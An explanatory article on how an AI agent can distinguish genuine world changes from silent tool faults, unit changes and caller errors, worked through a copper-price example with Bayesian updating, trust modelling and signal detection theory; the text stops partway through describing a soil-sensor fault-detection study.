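# Telling real-world change from tool malfunction in what an AI agent observes

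## One surprising value, four possible explanations

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, works towards a goal over many steps. The model can learn current facts, such as a price, a stock level or the contents of a file, only through tools, which are separate pieces of software that search the web, calculate, query a database or operate a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and the code that joins them to the model the agent's "scaffolding". The harness is the part of that code that runs the model's requests and passes back the results.

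A tool sometimes returns a value the agent did not expect. The world may have changed, or something may have gone wrong between the world and the agent, and often the agent cannot tell which from the value alone. People who run rain gauges and other sensors faced this problem long before language models existed, because they had to decide whether an odd reading meant odd weather or a broken instrument. An agent is usually in a worse position than they are because it cannot go and inspect the instrument.

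### Tool calls and tool returns

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard for connecting language models to outside software, gives a simple example. The model has a list of available tools, including get_weather, which needs a location. The model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the argument "New York", and the harness sends it to a server. The server sends back a short text reporting a temperature of 72°F and partly cloudy skies, plus a field called isError set to false. The tool return is whatever a tool sends back after a call, and it is the agent's only view of that part of the world.

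When a call fails openly, the return carries an error. In another of the standard's examples, an agent tries to book a departure on a date that has already passed. The return has isError set to true, and its text explains that the date must be in the future and gives the current date. The agent needs no knowledge of air travel to see that the call failed, and it can pick a later date and try again. The protocol's adopted proposal *input validation errors as tool execution errors* sends errors about bad arguments to the model so that it can correct them without human help.

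A wrong value in the right format comes with no error message. A tool's designer can publish an output schema, a machine-readable description of the format a return must have, and software can check each return against it. The standard's example schema for a weather tool requires a field named temperature that holds a number. It mentions the unit, Celsius, only in a description for readers, which the automatic check ignores. If the server switched to Fahrenheit and sent 72, the return would pass the check. A silent fault is a cause of wrong returns that produces no error message and leaves the format intact.

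Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, looked for such faults in 15 public research APIs (an API is an interface that lets one program send requests to another). They sent each API a few plausible mistakes, such as a slightly misnamed filter, and 11 of the 15 returned a success code with a result that did not fit the request at least once. This figure does not measure how often everyday calls go wrong. They argue more generally that such a response is consistent with itself, so inspecting it alone cannot expose the fault. The agent or its harness has to send further queries.

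Agents are more likely to notice an explicit error than a plausible wrong value. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long tasks that draw on large collections of tools, agents used the bad value from a silent failure in later steps in 42.2% of cases, but never did so with the text of an explicit error. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%, against 26.8% when nothing was wrong. Conventional software tests can miss silent failures too. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed only one personal-assistant agent in daily use, but it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks. People who looked at the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while the tests mostly kept passing.

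### A copper price of 9,072

Suppose a manufacturer has an agent that buys raw materials. The agent expects a copper price near 10,000 dollars per tonne, and the price usually moves by about 150 dollars a day. The agent calls its price tool, which returns 9,072.

The example uses round figures to keep the arithmetic simple. (Copper in London reached a record of 14,779 dollars per tonne on 8 September 2026, according to Reuters' *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data* (2026).) The returned price is 928 dollars, or 9.3%, below the expected price, a gap about six times an ordinary day's movement. Yet it is a positive number of the right type and a possible price for copper. At least four things could explain it.

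The first possible explanation is world change, meaning that the market has fallen and the returned value is correct. Copper prices do move this much, though seldom in a day. The New York price dropped 15.43% over November 2026, the largest one-month fall since September 2011, according to Morningstar's *Comex Copper Ends the Month 15.43% Lower at $5.4620* (2026). A value of 9,072 is therefore much more surprising if the agent last saw a price yesterday than if it last saw one five weeks ago.

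Or the data behind the tool may have changed in meaning, coverage or unit, which is source change. Here the provider has begun to quote copper per short ton, the American unit, which the engineering reference site eFunda gives as 907.18474 kilograms. That is about 0.9072 of a tonne, so copper at 10,000 dollars per tonne costs 9,072 dollars per short ton. The market has not moved, and the number is correct as a price per short ton. It becomes a wrong return, one that misstates the world, only because the agent reads it as a price per tonne.

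Mixed units are normal in this market. London quotes copper per tonne and New York quotes it per pound. A switch to pounds would be hard to miss, since the agent would see something like 5.46 where it expected thousands. A switch to short tons would be harder to notice because it would lower the figure by about 9%, roughly as much as a real slump would.

Tool malfunction means that the tool computed, fetched or delivered the value wrongly. A bug may have mangled some digits, or the tool may have served a stored price from last spring. Kraishan mentions such stale values, which are correctly typed but wrong. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gives an example from data analysis in which the tool returns a plausible amount attached to the wrong store. The table it read from still has the correct pairing, so the error arose between the table and the agent.

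The last possible explanation is caller error, meaning the agent sent the wrong request or had a mistaken expectation. The London Metal Exchange (LME), for example, prices copper separately for each delivery date. LME's *contract specifications* list daily dates out to three months, then weekly dates out to six months, then monthly dates as far as 123 months ahead. An agent that wants copper this quarter but requests a contract years away may get a correct price for the wrong date.

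Real services sometimes mishandle requests without warning. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four nearly identical queries to a commercial people-search service. A search for staff of seniority "vp" at companies in a certain size range, written "51,200", found 28,417 people. Replacing "vp" with "vice_president" found none. Keeping "vp" but writing the range as "51-200" found 160,884, the same number as leaving the range out, so the server had evidently ignored the range. All four queries returned the standard HTTP success code.

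Li and colleagues argue that the model has done nothing wrong in such cases, since the service's machine-readable description does not rule out "vice_president". Several of them work for Monid, the company whose platform carried these queries. They have a point, and one could equally blame the server for discarding the range. But "caller error" here means only that the request is the thing to change, whoever is at fault. With the right spelling and a comma in the range, the same server gives the right count.

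What the agent ought to do depends on which explanation holds:

| Explanation | What 9,072 is | Price per tonne | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| World change | Today's price per tonne | 9,072 | Act on the value |
| Source change | Today's price per short ton | About 10,000 | Reinterpret it: divide by 0.9072, now and on later calls |
| Tool malfunction | An artefact of the fault | Unknown | Discard it and get a price some other way |
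| Caller error | The price of another contract | Unknown until the agent asks again | Repeat the request correctly |

These responses are not interchangeable. LME copper trades in lots of 25 tonnes. If the market has really fallen and the agent "corrects" the figure for short tons, it will budget 250,000 dollars for a lot that costs 226,800. If the provider has changed its unit and the agent takes the figure at face value, it will budget 23,200 dollars too little. If it discards the value after a unit change, it gives up a good data source whose figures needed only one division. And if it just repeats its request after a unit change, it will get 9,072 again, which it could easily mistake for confirmation.

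More than one explanation can be true at once. The market can fall 3% in the same week that the provider changes its unit, and the agent then sees about 8,800, which neither change explains alone.

### Where errors come from, according to Sun and colleagues

Kraishan and Dip and colleagues both build on earlier work by Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, which set out where a tool's errors can come from. A tool's output *o* depends on the input the model gives it, *i*; on the context, *c*, meaning everything else the system knows about the task and its surroundings; and on the tool itself, *t*. A star marks the ideal version of each, so that $o^*$ is the output the tool ought to have produced, and *d* measures the distance between the actual and the ideal. The output stays within a tolerance ε if all three ingredients stay within tolerances of their own:

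$$d(i,i^*)<\epsilon_i \;\wedge\; d(c,c^*)<\epsilon_c \;\wedge\; d(t,t^*)<\epsilon_t \;\Rightarrow\; d(o,o^*)<\epsilon$$

A malformed input, such as a multiplication typed with the letter x, usually triggers an error message, while an ambiguous search query is well formed and runs without one. Context fails when the system has seen too little. For example, a household robot that has not yet opened the cupboards will plan badly however good its planner is. The tool itself can also fail when both input and context are fine. In the paper's example, an object detector labels a tomato as an apple and passes the label to the planner, which cannot detect the mistake.

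The tolerance ε marks the point beyond which an error lowers performance on the task, so the same value from the same tool can deserve scrutiny in one task and not in another. For a robot that has to fetch a tomato, a mislabelled loaf of bread does not matter. If an agent only has to check that one lot of copper fits a budget of 300,000 dollars, the lot fits at either price, and the agent does not need to explain the discrepancy. With a limit of 240,000 dollars, the answer depends on which price is right.

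Sun and colleagues then divide the agent's work into three successive tasks. In failure detection, the agent determines whether $d(o,o^*)$ exceeds ε. In fault assignment, it identifies which tool caused the error, if there are several, and whether the source was the input, the context or the tool itself. In recovery planning, it chooses between two kinds of remedy, "refine" (rewrite the input or fill in the context) and "replace" (improve the tool or switch to another). An explicit error message can make all three tasks unnecessary. When the error is silent, even failure detection is hard, and it is the only task covered by their experiments, which use a broken calculator and a simulated household robot.

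Two of the four copper explanations fit this scheme easily. Caller error is mostly a problem with the input, and tool malfunction is a problem with the tool. Source change is harder to place. The agent's context could be considered out of date, because it still has "per tonne" on file, but Sun and colleagues also count an incomplete database behind a search tool as a defect of the tool. The first reading would lead the agent to refine, while the second would lead it to replace a feed that works.

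World change has no place in the scheme at all. Sun and colleagues set out to explain wrong outputs, and if copper really costs 9,072 dollars then the output equals the ideal one, the error is zero and there is no fault to assign. The trouble is that the agent cannot observe $o^*$. It can only compare the return with its own expectation, *e*, and that gap has two parts:

$$o - e = (o - o^*) + (o^* - e)$$

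The left side is the surprise, here −928 dollars. The first term on the right is the tool's error, and the second is the difference between the truth and the expectation. If the market fell, the error is zero and the second term is −928. If the provider changed its unit while the market did not move, the error is −928 and the second term is zero, but the agent sees the same sum in both cases.

*Tools Fail* includes changes in the world among its examples, counting moved obstacles as a failure of context. In that example, the path planner's output is wrong because its map is out of date. The paper does not cover the opposite case, in which a correct output looks wrong because the agent's own information is out of date. A calculator could hardly produce that case, since the product of 120 and 131 never changes.

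The omitted case is a familiar problem with physical sensors. In *The Perils of Detecting Measurement Faults in Environmental Monitoring Networks*, Gupchup, Sharma and colleagues (2019) applied two common fault-detection methods to soil sensors around turtle nests in Maryland. Soil moisture jumped when rain began, and one of the methods' rules treats sudden jumps as faults. The methods classified up to 45% of the measurements taken during rain as faulty. Those readings were correct, and recording rare events like these is a large part of why scientists install such sensors.

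## How to weigh the explanations against each other

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, can put the four explanations of the copper price on one scale. It needs two quantities for each explanation. The prior is how probable the explanation was before the agent saw the reading. The likelihood is how probable this particular reading would be if the explanation were true. The agent multiplies the two, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1. Each result is a posterior, the probability of that explanation given the reading:

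$$P(E_i\mid o)=\frac{P(E_i)\,P(o\mid E_i)}{\sum_j P(E_j)\,P(o\mid E_j)}$$

Here $E_i$ is one of the explanations and $o$, as before, is the tool's output.

### The copper price worked through

All the numbers in this example are invented. The priors are rates per call, so a prior of 0.001 for tool malfunction means the tool malfunctions on one call in a thousand. "Close to 9,072" means within 100 dollars of it.

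| Explanation | Prior per call | Probability of a reading close to 9,072 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World change | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.000025 | 27% |
| Source change | 0.0002 | 0.30 | 0.000060 | 65% |
| Tool malfunction | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000002 | 2% |
| Caller error | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.000005 | 5% |

The products sum to 0.000092, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. On the other 99.8% of calls, nothing unusual has happened and the price has made an ordinary move. If ordinary moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 150 dollars, a drop this large would happen about once in 60 million days, so the agent can leave ordinary moves out of the calculation.

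Tool malfunction is the most common of the four explanations, five times as common as source change, but it ends up the least likely. A broken tool can return almost anything (a zero, a truncated figure, last spring's price), so it is unlikely to return a figure near 9,072. A source change is much more likely to produce one, because people quote copper in only a few units, and a price of 10,000 becomes almost exactly 9,072 in one of them. The likelihood of the figure is 0.30 under source change and 0.002 under tool malfunction, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.002 = 150 in favour of source change. This turns odds of 5 to 1 against source change into odds of 30 to 1 for it.

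The same reasoning applies to human witnesses. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, imagines a witness who tells the truth 75% of the time and who announces that ticket 1 has won a fair lottery of 100 tickets. If another ticket won, the chance that the witness falsely names ticket 1 is 25% divided by 99, since there are 99 possible false announcements. The likelihood ratio is therefore 297, which raises the probability that ticket 1 won from 1% to 75%. Condorcet's 1783 calculation left out the division by 99, which would make the ratio only 3 and the final probability about 3%.

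*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes Nous, an agent memory that assumes a fixed error rate and divides it evenly among all the wrong values. This assumption fits scrambled digits reasonably well but fits a change of unit poorly, because a change of unit turns a given true value into the same wrong value every time.

The ranking in the copper example is fragile. If the provider changes its units a tenth as often, with a prior of 0.00002, the probability of source change drops to 16% and that of world change rises to 66%. The two are equally probable at a prior of about 0.00008, or one call in 12,000, and few agents will know the rate that precisely. The likelihoods matter just as much. Suppose copper cost about 9,072 dollars last spring, and one malfunction in ten consists of returning last spring's price. The likelihood under malfunction then rises from 0.002 to about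 0.1, and malfunction becomes the most probable explanation, at 53%. The hypothesis that the tool is broken predicts hardly anything until someone specifies how it breaks, so most of the useful work is listing specific malfunctions.

### When a reading fits two explanations equally well

The likelihood ratio between source change and world change in the example is 0.30/0.05 = 6, because a real slump could have ended at many other prices. Now take two more specific stories. In one, the market fell by exactly 9.28%. In the other, the provider switched to short tons while the market stood still. Both predict 9,072, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the reading leaves the odds between them wherever the priors put them. Statisticians say that such explanations are not identifiable from the observation. (The exact slump has a small prior, being one of many possible slumps, which is why the totals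 in the table do not change.)

More thinking about the same reading can help only until the agent has the likelihoods right. An agent that has not noticed that a short ton is 0.9072 of a tonne will underestimate the likelihood of reading 9,072 under source change, and working out the conversion corrects the mistake. Once the likelihoods are right, the agent needs another observation before it has good reason to move the odds.

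Sometimes the next reading is enough to tell a lasting change from a one-off outlier. In *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference*, Shinohara, Morita and colleagues (2026) describe a method for handling a jump that could be either. It prepares to loosen both the current estimate and the assumed link between the quantity and its readings, by a common factor, and the next reading determines whether the loosening stays in force. In simulations, no setting they tried for three simpler methods beat it at both following lasting changes and staying steady after outliers. A comparison model with inside information about the task followed changes better but was less steady after outliers. *Robust Bayesian inference in complex models with possibility theory* (2022) makes the general point that, when a system judges data as they arrive, only future observations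 can help tell a change-point from an outlier.

Waiting works less well for copper. A garbled number would probably vanish on the next call, but if the tool had switched to short tons, later readings would stay near 9,072, just as they would after a real slump. Markets tend to move in proportion to the price, so the daily movements would also shrink by the same 9% in both cases. More calls to this tool would then not help distinguish a slump from a change of unit.

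An agent should then be able to say that it does not know. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends marking a coding agent's failure "unresolved" if the evidence cannot distinguish among the plausible causes, and recording the missing observation that would have distinguished them. For the copper price, that observation could be the provider's current statement of the price's unit.

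### Revising belief and trust together

So far we have treated the tool's fault rate as fixed. In practice, a surprising result is also evidence about the tool, so the agent should revise its view of the market and its trust in the tool at the same time.

Philosophers have worked out how to do this for testimony. The best-known model comes from Bovens and Hartmann (2004), in *Bayesian Epistemology*. It has three yes-or-no variables: whether a hypothesis is true, whether the source is reliable, and whether the source reports that the hypothesis is true. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable one behaves like a coin toss and affirms the hypothesis with probability *a*, whatever the facts. If *h* is the prior probability of the hypothesis and *r* the prior probability that the source is reliable, a positive report changes them to

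$$P(H\mid \text{report})=\frac{h\,[r+(1-r)a]}{hr+(1-r)a},\qquad P(\text{reliable}\mid \text{report})=\frac{hr}{hr+(1-r)a}$$

Suppose an agent gives a copper slump a 5% chance (*h*), trusts its tool at 90%, and puts the chance that a random source would report a slump (*a*) at one half. If the tool reports a slump, the agent's belief in the slump should rise from 5% to 50%, and its trust in the tool should drop from 90% to 47%. Trust drops whenever *h* is smaller than *a*, because a random source would then have been more likely than a truthful one to make the report.

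People reason roughly like this. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave volunteers short texts, such as one in which a clinical nurse specialist recommends valium for a severe cough. The volunteers gave more weight to claims from more reliable sources, and they also changed their opinion of a source according to how expected its claim was.

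However, an improbable report does not always count against the reporter. In McGrew's lottery, trust in the witness stays at 75% after he announces that ticket 1 has won, because every possible announcement was equally improbable. Likewise, a copper price of exactly 10,013.50 is improbable, but that alone is no reason to distrust the tool that reports it. Then a second, equally reliable witness, who knows nothing of the first, says that ticket 2 has won. This raises the probability that ticket 2 won from about 0.25% to 43%, but lowers trust in each witness from 75% to 43%. Trust in the second witness falls because ticket 1 was by then a far more probable announcement.

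McGrew also objects to how Bovens and Hartmann define reliability. Only a perfect witness counts as reliable in their model, but hardly any real witness is perfect, and an imperfect witness's errors usually have some connection with the truth. Their model is too simple for tools as well. A feed that has switched to short tons still follows the market perfectly and is wrong by the same factor every time, but an agent that can only classify its tools as reliable or random would discard it.

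When trust applies to a source as a whole, repeated reports from that source also add less evidence than reports from separate sources. If two separate tools, each with 90% trust, independently report the slump, the agent's belief should reach 95%. If one tool reports it twice, and its answers would be independent 50/50 guesses if it were unreliable, belief should reach only 66%. If an unreliable tool would simply repeat its first answer, belief should stay at 50% after the second report. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) includes this caution in its calculations by not counting reports from one source of unknown reliability as independent, or a copy of an earlier report as new evidence.

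A deeper problem with judging a source by whether it agrees with you is that you may be wrong. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated agents that received evidence about a single claim over 50 time steps. Some agents started with a trust of about 0.66 and revised it according to how well each report matched their current belief, while others kept their trust at 0.66. Those that revised their trust were hardly more accurate, and they were more prone to split into opposed camps, with at least one agent more than 99.9% sure of the claim and another less than 0.1% sure. Among agents that did not talk to each other, only those that revised their trust split this way.

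A buying agent could entrench an error in the same way. Suppose a feed changes its unit and the agent accepts the new figure of 9,072 without noticing the change. The next day's figure of 9,080 fits the agent's new expectation, so it trusts the feed more. When a second feed correctly returns 10,010, the second feed looks broken to the agent.

*Why Bayesian agents polarize* traces the split in such simulations to the combination of expectation-based trust with the possibility that a source is systematically biased, and argues that polarisation may be rational. That may well be right about agents with no other evidence, but it does little to help a manufacturer that needs the correct price. An agent that can compare its tool's returns with later outcomes has better evidence to use.

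### A changing world or a noisy instrument

Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied a neighbouring problem: how far should a learner move its estimate after a surprise? Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, distinguish volatility, the speed at which the true value changes, from stochasticity, the noise in each observation. Both make readings more surprising, but they call for opposite responses. In the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity, the estimate moves by a fraction α of the surprise:

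$$\alpha=\frac{w+v}{w+v+s}$$

Here *w* is the variance of the current estimate, *v* is the volatility and *s* is the stochasticity, both expressed as variances. Suppose the copper agent knew yesterday's price exactly, so *w* is zero, and the price typically moves by 150 dollars a day. If the tool's readings are typically off by 15 dollars, α is 0.99 and a reading of 9,072 moves the estimate from 10,000 to 9,081. If the readings are typically off by 450 dollars, α is 0.1 and the estimate moves only to 9,907.

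In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) had 18 volunteers choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. In a stable phase, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase, the favoured colour was correct 80% of the time and switched every 30 or 40 trials. The volunteers adjusted in the right direction, giving new outcomes more weight in the volatile phase, much as an ideal Bayesian learner did. The effect may depend on the method of analysis. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, which averaged learning rates trial by trial, found no significant effect of volatility and suggests the unequal lengths of the two phases as a possible reason.

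The same surprise should raise or lower the learning rate, depending on whether surprises usually come from lasting changes or one-off events. Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, asked people to place a shield where they expected a hidden cannon to fire. People moved the shield a lot when surprising shots meant that someone had re-aimed the cannon, but only a little when those shots were one-off strays.

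A learner that knows neither the volatility nor the noise can still tell them apart by comparing several readings. A change in the true value carries over into later readings, so consecutive readings resemble each other, whereas noise varies from one reading to the next. Piray and Daw built a model that uses this difference to estimate both quantities at once. Disabling the part that estimates noise made the model treat noise as change, and disabling the part that estimates volatility made it treat change as noise.

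Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, found people who mistake noise for real change and people who do the reverse. Their 2,532 participants tried to catch bags of coins from a hidden bird. The bird's movement supplied the volatility, and wind supplied the noise. On average the participants responded correctly to both, which is much stronger evidence for the volatility effect than 18 volunteers could give. But 349 of them learned faster when the wind was stronger, as if the bird had moved more, and 315 learned more slowly when the bird did move more. An agent that doesn't allow for tool faults would similarly treat every bad result as a real change, while one that doesn't allow for real change would blame the tool.

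These models help more with occasional glitches than with changes in the source. They assume that the noise in each reading is independent, but a change of unit multiplies every later reading by the same factor. Readings after the change still resemble each other, so the model would record the change as a real fall in the price.

### Where an agent's priors could come from

The best basis for estimating a tool's fault rate is what Hahn and colleagues call an outcome-based estimate. The makers of a pregnancy test compare its results with who turns out to be pregnant, and a buying agent can likewise compare the prices its tool returned with later invoices. The agent can turn such a record into a rate using a beta distribution, which treats the prior as a number of imaginary earlier calls. If the agent starts with one fault in 1,000 imaginary calls and then logs two faults in 5,000 real ones,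 its estimate becomes three in 6,000, or 0.0005.

The number of imaginary calls matters when faults are rare. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) uses a prior worth only two observations. In its worked example, a step's estimated chance of success rises from 0.70 to 0.85 after two successes, then drops to 0.68 after one failure. With a prior this weak, a fault on the first call would raise an estimated fault rate from 0.001 to 0.33.

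The harness can do this arithmetic without extra calls to the language model. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) describes a version of its method that tracks the probability of a correct final answer from recorded tool outcomes alone. But a log of error messages contains no silent faults, so somebody has to check a sample of apparently normal returns against the truth.

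Changelogs, in which providers list alterations to their services, are mainly evidence about source change. A notice of new units this month might raise the prior for source change from 0.0002 to 0.01, which would raise its posterior in the copper example to 99%. An empty changelog is evidence against source change only if the provider usually announces such changes. For world change, the agent can count how often copper has moved this far over an interval as long as the one since its last reading. For caller error, it can count how often it has had to correct its own requests.

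Nandi, Nayak and colleagues (2012) point out in *Hypothesis Testing and Decision Theoretic Approach for Fault Detection* that engineers can measure a sensor's detection and fault probabilities in experiments beforehand, but cannot estimate the prior probability of the event it is meant to detect. They use a Bayesian test when that prior is known, and otherwise a Neyman–Pearson test, which needs no prior and limits the rate of one kind of error.

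An agent that draws lessons from its own failures can also acquire bad priors. In *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026), language-model agents wrote rules for themselves after reviewing damaged records of their work. In one spreadsheet task, the agent blamed its failure on garbled or truncated output and wrote a rule about the trustworthiness of tool output. Such rules did not help with later tasks and took up space that should have gone to knowledge about the tasks. A model also may not make full use of a prior it is given. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), reliability labels only partly reduced how often models adopted wrong web-search results.

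With no information, an agent might give every explanation the same prior. In the copper example, source change would then get 83% and tool malfunction under 1%. But equal priors are still an assumption, and they depend on how the agent lists the explanations. If it split "tool malfunction" into ten kinds, malfunction would get ten shares instead of one. Treating everything as fully possible doesn't solve the problem either. *Robust Bayesian inference in complex models with possibility theory* shows that a detector that treats a change as fully possible at every step cannot detect changes, because the most likely explanation is then that a change happens every time.

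A more honest method is to run the calculation with a range of priors. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for the failure rates of agents and reports a range of estimates instead of a single number. If the copper agent knows only that its provider changes units somewhere between once in 500 calls and once in 50,000, the posterior probability of a source change ranges from 16% to 95%. The agent would learn more from finding out how often the provider changes its units than from studying the number 9,072 further.

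## False alarms against missed changes

Once the copper agent has a probability for each explanation, it still has to decide whether to act on the price. Accepting a wrong return is a miss, and distrusting a correct one is a false alarm. The agent could avoid all misses by distrusting every return, or all false alarms by trusting every return, but any change in how suspicious it is reduces one error by increasing the other.

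### Separating discrimination from caution

Signal detection theory is the standard account of this trade-off. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a version in which an observer receives evidence of varying strength and reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. For an agent, the signal is a wrong return, and the evidence is how suspicious the return looks. Wrong returns look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but some wrong returns look ordinary and some correct ones look odd, so no threshold sorts them all correctly.

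The hit rate is the share of wrong returns that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct returns that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper on computer break-ins, Axelsson (1999) gives the example of someone who calls everything with a large red nose a clown. That person will identify every clown but will also mistake Rudolph the reindeer for one. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the point where the agent never raises an alarm to the point where it always does. A better detector has a higher hit rate at any given false-alarm rate.

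A single number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), can describe the whole curve if the evidence from correct and wrong returns follows two bell curves of the same width. It is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves, in standard deviations, and *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual way to calculate it from the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

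$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *z* converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. A detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a d′ of 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.61. With a stricter threshold, the same detector would have a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With a looser threshold, the rates would be 99% and 10%. The detector's ability to discriminate, which d′ measures, is the same at all three thresholds.

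A hit rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Skinner and Giesbrecht discuss people who watch for rare targets over long periods and detect fewer of them as time passes. Researchers have usually attributed this decline to a loss of sensitivity, but a stricter threshold would also lower the hit rate. Unless it starts near zero, the false-alarm rate can separate the two causes, because it rises when sensitivity drops and falls when the threshold becomes stricter. Similarly, an agent that flags most wrong tool results may just be flagging correct ones too. Kraishan's rates of 58.8% for plausible wrong values and 26.8% when nothing was wrong correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.8.

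### What each error costs

To choose a threshold, the agent needs to know what its errors cost. Suppose that accepting a wrong copper price costs the manufacturer 5,000 dollars in botched orders, and rejecting a correct price costs 2,000 dollars in delay. (These figures are invented, like the probabilities in the copper example.) Let *p* be the probability that the return is right. If the agent trusts the return, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × 5,000 dollars, and if it rejects the return, its expected loss is *p* × 2,000 dollars. Trusting is cheaper when the first amount is smaller, and rearranging the inequality gives the rule:

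$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{\text{cost of accepting a wrong value}}{\text{cost of rejecting a right value}} = \frac{5{,}000}{2{,}000} = 2.5$$

The agent should trust a return when the odds that it is right are better than 2.5 to 1, a probability above 2.5/3.5, or about 0.714.

The reading of 9,072 is right only if the market really fell, which has a probability of 27%. Trusting it would cost about 3,600 dollars on average and rejecting it about 540, so the agent should reject it. If the provider changed its units a tenth as often, a real slump would be by far the most probable explanation, at 66%, but the agent should still not act on the price, because 66% is below the threshold of 71.4%. If accepting a wrong price cost only 500 dollars, the threshold would drop to 20%, and the agent should act on 9,072 even at the original probability of 27%, when the reading is probably wrong.

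One fixed level of suspicion therefore cannot suit every task. In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) object that research typically studies ambiguous signals or variable payoffs, but not both. Their example is a clinician deciding on a biopsy, who has to interpret unclear signs of disease and also faces an outcome that is less predictable for some patients than for others. Similarly, a buying agent's loss from a wrong price depends on how much copper it is about to order. The right level of suspicion also depends on what the agent does after an alarm. If it can easily check the value instead of discarding it, a false alarm does less harm and the agent can be more suspicious.

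### Why most alarms can be false

Wrong returns are usually rare, so most alarms are false even when the detector is good. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, 10 of which return wrong values, and its detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 9 of the 10 wrong returns. It also raises about 100 false alarms, 1% of the 9,990 correct returns. Only 9 of the 109 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

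The next table applies the costs from the copper example to these 10,000 calls. Each row uses the same detector, with a d′ of 3.61, at a different threshold.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Share of alarms that are correct | Cost of all errors, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no alarms) | 0 | – | 50,000 |
| 0.027% | 56% | 68% | 27,500 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 41% | 35,100 |
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 204,800 |
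| 10% | 99% | 1% | 1,998,500 |

Here, a detector that catches nine out of ten wrong returns costs the manufacturer four times as much as having no detector. The cheapest threshold catches only a little over half of them. Before the agent looks at a return, the odds that it is right are 999 to 1. The agent should stop trusting it only when those odds drop to 2.5 to 1, so the evidence has to favour a fault by about 400 to 1. The general point, that catching more wrong returns can cost more overall, doesn't depend on the exact shape of the bell curves. The figures for the strictest threshold do, because they assume the curves are accurate far from their centres, where real data often depart from them.

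Axelsson made the same argument about computer security, with a hypothetical site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector flagged every intrusive record and had a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 98% would be false. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the hit rate, limits how useful such a system can be, and expected security officers to learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. The same arithmetic applies to any monitor that looks for something rare.

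### Real events look like faults

An average false-alarm rate also does not show when the false alarms occur. When a tool returns a correct result, any surprise in it comes from the world. An agent that raises an alarm whenever a result is very surprising will therefore raise its false alarms when the world differs most from what the agent expected.

Suppose the copper agent rejects any price that differs from the one it expected by more than 600 dollars, which is four times an ordinary day's movement. If ordinary movements follow a bell curve, they will exceed this limit less than once in 10,000 calls. Large real changes happen about five times in 10,000 calls, at the rate assumed earlier. If all of them exceed 600 dollars, the agent will reject every one, so its false-alarm rate on real slumps will be 100% even though its overall false-alarm rate is below 0.06%.

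An agent that compares explanations can do better than one that only measures surprise. In the copper example, if the price had dropped by a similar amount but to a figure that no change of unit could explain, and the other numbers had stayed the same, the probability of a real slump would be 78%, which is high enough to trust the return. This works only when faults and real events leave different traces in the data, and often they do not.

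Soil moisture during rain is one example. The study by Gupchup and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, used three small wireless sensor units at turtle nests from June to November 2007. Every ten minutes, each unit recorded soil moisture and the temperature inside its own case. A weather station about 700 metres away recorded 21 major rain events totalling 158 hours. The researchers removed the faulty readings from one month of data and used the rest of that month to train their methods to recognize normal readings. They didn't know which readings in the other months were faulty, so they inserted artificial faults: isolated spikes in 1.5% of the data and noisy stretches in 6.5%.

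The study tested two simple rules and a statistical method. The SHORT rule rejects a reading that differs too much from the one before. The NOISE rule rejects a whole six-hour stretch if its readings vary much more, or much less, than those in the training data. The statistical method, linear least-squares estimation, predicts each sensor's reading from its neighbours' readings and rejects the reading if it is too far from the prediction.

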